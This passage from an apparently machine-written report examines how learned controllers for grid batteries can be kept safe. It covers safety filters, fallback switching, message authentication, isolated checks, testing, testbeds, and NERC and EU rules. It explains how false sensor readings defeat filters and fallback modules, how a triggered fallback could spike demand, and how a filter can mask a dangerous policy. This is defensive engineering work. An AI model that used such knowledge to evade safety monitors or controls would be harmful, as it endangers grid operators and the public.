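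These results need independent repetition. The manuscript still contains a note about inserting figures, and it gives two different accounts of what replaces a blocked action. Twenty tests are also too few to show that failures are rare, because a controller that passes all 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Including a filter in training lets the policy learn to work within the limits but takes more computation. In a pendulum simulation, *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that correcting actions to the edge of the safe set made training take at least four times as long. Engineers can avoid the extra computation by adding the filter after training, but the policy may then keep outputting actions that the filter has to change.

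Another approach is to prove that the trained policy itself respects the limits. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, did this for a simulated home and reported a safety margin of about 2°C. The proof covers how the policy responds to the temperatures it receives, so it would not protect a room whose thermometer an attacker controls.

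Proofs and tests of a policy also lose value if the policy keeps changing. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a system that controls buildings' cooling valves every five minutes and learns from new data every night. Its built-in safety envelope can stay the same while the policy changes.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In a Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the equipment until a decision module hands control to a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. The module has to switch while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, developed a way to calculate when to switch. Their method uses a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that proves the simpler controller can keep the system safe.

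For the site battery, the simple controller could just stop discharging at 40 kWh. The module checks the charge every $\Delta$ hours, and the policy could discharge at 100 kW until the next check, so the module must switch when

$$E-40<\frac{100\,\Delta}{0.95}$$

It has to switch at about 66 kWh with a check every 15 minutes, but can wait until about 42 kWh with a check every minute. More frequent checks therefore let the learned policy use more of the battery.

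Damare and colleagues applied their method to a microgrid run by a learned policy, and the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the policy. But the module needs the true state to decide when to switch, so with the false reading of 140 kWh it would leave the learned policy in control.

A good fallback controller therefore needs few inputs. At the Portuguese site, where a once-a-day plan came close to the best possible result, switching to a simple timetable would probably worsen performance only slightly. Power grids are harder because doing nothing soon fails, so the fallback would have to be a conventional controller or a human operator.

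Switching to the fallback controller can also disturb the grid if many devices switch at once. If 5,000 batteries are each supplying 90 kW and all stop together, demand on the grid rises by 450 MW. Spreading the change evenly over ten minutes would limit the rise to 45 MW per minute. Without this gradual change, an attacker who can trigger the fallback could use it to cause a sudden rise in demand.

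### Authenticated messages and trusted devices

Authentication lets a controller check who sent a reading and whether anyone has changed it on the way. The sender and receiver share a secret key $k$. The sender uses the key to calculate a short tag from the reading $z$ and a message number $n$:

$$\text{tag}=\mathrm{MAC}_k(z,n)$$

An attacker who alters a reading cannot calculate a matching tag without the key. The message number increases with each message, so the receiver can recognise a replay. Tags on commands protect the link to the inverter in the same way.

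Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking messages. It also does not help if the attacker controls the meter, because the meter will add a valid tag to a false value. For batteries that act every 15 minutes, managing keys for thousands of devices is likely to be a bigger burden than calculating the tags.

Remote attestation can help detect compromised devices. A device sends evidence of which software it is running, and another computer compares this with the approved version. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) adapts the idea to smart meters, which have little computing power. But a device running approved software can still send false values if someone tampers with the sensor's wiring.

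The evidence also gets old, because an attacker who takes over a device just after a check can use it until the next one. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) reports a new check every two seconds in a system for connected vehicles, with a maximum permitted interval of ten seconds. Ten seconds hardly matters for a controller that acts every 15 minutes, but it is a long time for a battery that corrects the grid's frequency.

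### Checks that run in isolation

An attacker who takes over the controller's computer could switch off a filter that runs on it. The filter can survive the attack if it runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the software cannot change. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) tested a check that runs in such an environment with a controller for a car's anti-lock brakes.

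The isolated software receives the sensor data first and passes it to the controller. It then checks whether the brakes respond within normal limits. If they don't, a second controller with no network connection takes over.

In the most severe simulated attack, the distance needed to brake from 126 to 18 kilometres per hour rose from 62.9 to 90.7 metres without the check and to 63.9 metres with it. Detection took 0.18 seconds in this case and up to 0.88 seconds for attacks with smaller effects.

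Longari and colleagues also measured how long the check takes on a small processor. It took 502 microseconds when it calculated the limits each time and 27 microseconds when it looked them up in a stored table. The brake controller runs every 5 milliseconds, so the check uses about 10% or 0.5% of the available time. Either delay would be negligible for a battery controller that runs every 15 minutes.

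They recommend keeping the main controller outside the isolated part, particularly if it uses machine learning. A large neural network is difficult to verify, and an update route into the isolated part would give attackers another way in. A short filter is a better candidate for running inside the isolated part.

The method assumes that the sensor data is genuine, so it would not have caught the false charge reading. Its formula for limits suits controllers that move a quantity towards a fixed target, but a battery policy has no such target, so engineers would have to use limits on power and charge instead.

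### What human approval can add

Operators can catch a command that makes no sense only if they have time to think and something to compare it with. An operator who sees a charge of 70% on the screen would also approve the harmful discharge. A separate display showing the independent sensor's value would give the operator a reason to refuse.

Workload is the other limit. One battery makes 96 decisions a day, and a fleet of 5,000 makes 480,000. People asked to approve each one would soon do so without checking. Requiring approval makes more sense for rare decisions with large consequences, such as installing a new policy or sending a command that changes the fleet's total power by more than 50 MW.

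CISA and its eight partner agencies advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without human involvement. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment manually. Human approval is therefore a poor substitute for automatic limits when a controller has to act within seconds.

### Tests before deployment

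Testing usually starts in simulation and moves towards real equipment. The nine agencies recommend starting on dedicated test systems, then using more realistic equipment that is not in service. This second stage can include hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real controller or inverter exchanges signals with a simulated grid. Operators should test the system in service only after these steps.

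Between these steps, engineers can let the policy receive live data without carrying out its commands. This shows how the policy handles real sensor noise and missing readings, but not how its errors build up, because its actions do not affect what it observes next.

A test also has to be hard enough to distinguish good controllers from bad ones. In *PowerZooJax*, every method had zero or almost zero voltage violations under ordinary conditions. Differences in safety appeared only when the researchers narrowed the permitted voltage band to within 4% of nominal.

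A good filter can also hide a dangerous policy. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) recommends counting the policy's violations before and after the filter corrects them, then repeating the test with the final protective layer switched off. For the site battery, this would reveal a policy that depends on the filter every evening and would fail as soon as the filter received a false reading.

### Public testbeds and the Georgia Tech project

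In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed. According to CESER (2026), utilities and vendors can upload models used for energy operations, planning or grid management and run attacks on them. The results show how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs during failures. Users can compare several models under the same attacks.

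The launch announcement gives no test results. It also does not state whether the testbed can run a policy in a loop with a simulated grid, which matters because one bad battery command changes the conditions for the next command.

In July the same partners added Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents. Testers can either change a single part of the set-up, such as the instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or make a task harder until the model fails (CESER, 2026). The second method would also suit a battery policy. Engineers could increase the error in its readings until the grid connection overloads. They would learn more from this than from a pass at one chosen error level.

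The US National Laboratory of the Rockies is also developing a structured way to attack AI models in a controlled setting. The laboratory's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes its work with Cornell Tech, which includes hardware-in-the-loop tests for local networks and microgrids.

Georgia Tech leads DerGuard, a $4.2 million project on the security of distributed energy resources. The project began in September 2024, and its first phase was due to end in September 2026. Georgia Tech says it aims to find and fix weaknesses automatically, using AI along with analysis of individual devices and the wider system.

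The University of Illinois tests whether attacks that seem possible in theory work on physical equipment. Smith (2026) explains in *Securing the Grid's Edge* that the university's researchers study known weaknesses in inverters and test them on industrial controllers with similar control logic. They also built a typical solar installation in the laboratory using information from companies. The National Laboratory of the Rockies uses AI and this design to map possible attack routes.

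The Illinois equipment handles data but carries no live power, so the tests can show whether an attacker could reach a device and change its settings, but not measure the resulting voltage or damage. DerGuard also uses AI mainly to find and stop attacks, so it is not primarily a test of learned controllers. Its leader, Saman Zonouz, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the grid should keep running safely even when an AI system fails or is compromised.

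### What a test report should state

A report that a policy "withstood an attack" is of little use unless it states the conditions. The next table lists the details an operator would need, with invented entries for the site battery.

| Subject | What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Which data the attacker can read and change, what the attacker knows, and whether the attack adapts to the defences | Can change the network's charge reading, has a copy of the policy and knows the filter's rules |
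| Budget | Largest error in physical units, how fast it can grow, and how long the attack lasts | Up to 90 kWh, growing by at most 5 kWh per step, for one evening |
| Physical effect | Worst result and its duration, as well as the average | 190 kW through a 150 kW connection for 15 minutes, no reserve left |
| Comparisons | Results with no attack, with random errors of the same size, and with a conventional controller | Reserve intact with no attack and with random errors |
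| Protection | Results with and without each filter or device limit, and how often it intervened | Reserve lost in 40 of 100 tests without the inverter's limit and in none with it |
| Repetition | Number of tests and separately trained policies, including the worst one | Five policies, 100 tests each |

The report should also identify the exact version of the policy, filter and device settings, because the result may no longer apply if any of them changes.

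### What the nine agencies recommend

The joint guidance of December 2025 has four principles: understand AI, decide whether it suits the task, establish oversight and testing, and prepare for failure. Under the second principle, operators should consider whether an established technology already meets their needs, as one did at the Portuguese battery site.

The agencies' most useful advice for learned controllers concerns what happens when they fail. Operators should define safe limits, set thresholds at which a conventional system or manual control takes over, log the AI system's inputs and outputs, and include its failure in their emergency plans. The agencies add that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

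The agencies prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access. This works well for forecasts and maintenance advice. But a controller in the cloud has to send commands back, so it needs the kind of connection the agencies want operators to avoid.

The guidance also advises operators to ask vendors, when purchasing a product, which AI features it contains, where the models run, and whether operators can switch those features off. CISA and its partners state that all actions under the document are voluntary. They also note that current international AI standards mainly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

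### Binding rules in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, these standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and they take effect. NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, classify systems as having a high, medium or low impact on the grid and set stricter requirements for higher-impact systems.

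No CIP standard appears to deal specifically with learned controllers. A controller inside a covered system must meet the same requirements as other software there. Schlottmann likewise writes in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI does not change companies' basic obligations.

Two recent standards could affect the data and access routes of a learned controller. CIP-012-2 took effect on 1 July 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026*, 2026). It protects real-time operational data exchanged between control centres (Certrec, *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*), but not the link between a controller and a battery. FERC's final rule on CIP-003-11, which covers low-impact systems, appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in March. Companies have time to prepare before its new duties apply.

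The standards' limited coverage is a larger gap. In a January roadmap, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the high- and medium-impact rules. A 100 kW site battery is far too small for the standards to cover individually. A vendor that controls 5,000 such batteries could switch 500 MW, but it may also fall outside the standards because they apply to registered companies and defined parts of the grid.

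Model updates are another weak point. CIP-010 requires operators of higher-impact systems to record their software and approve changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how an AI model behaves without changing anything in that record. New policy parameters should therefore count as a software change and trigger the same tests, even where the standard does not clearly require it.

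NERC's newer proposed rules for "computational loads" would govern data centres as large electricity users, not the software that controls a grid or battery. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would apply to sites such as data centres that draw at least 50 MW. NERC submitted the proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

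### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or heating. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also protect the systems against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model.

The Act does not place every learned energy controller in this class. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that only reduces a building's energy bill, and is constrained by independent device limits, probably falls outside this definition, while one that keeps a network's voltage within safe limits is more likely to meet it. However, the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly,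 as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, so the classification of controllers that do the main job of running a grid is open to dispute.

Under the 2024 text, these high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Companies need to check which date applies to their system before treating a duty as binding.

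| Document | Legal force | Relevance to a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance by nine agencies | Voluntary | Covers limits, fallback, testing and human oversight directly |
| CIP-012-2 | Binding on covered companies since July 2026 | Protects data between control centres |
| CIP-003-11 | Approved, with time to prepare | Security of low-impact systems |
| NERC rules for computational loads | Proposed | Cover data centres as electricity users |
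| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, with a start date that depends on the postponement | Apply if the controller is a safety component |

A site battery may fall outside all the binding rules in this table. Its owner can still make the agencies' advice enforceable through the purchase contract. For example, the contract can require a new test report with every policy update and a reserve limit that the vendor cannot change remotely.
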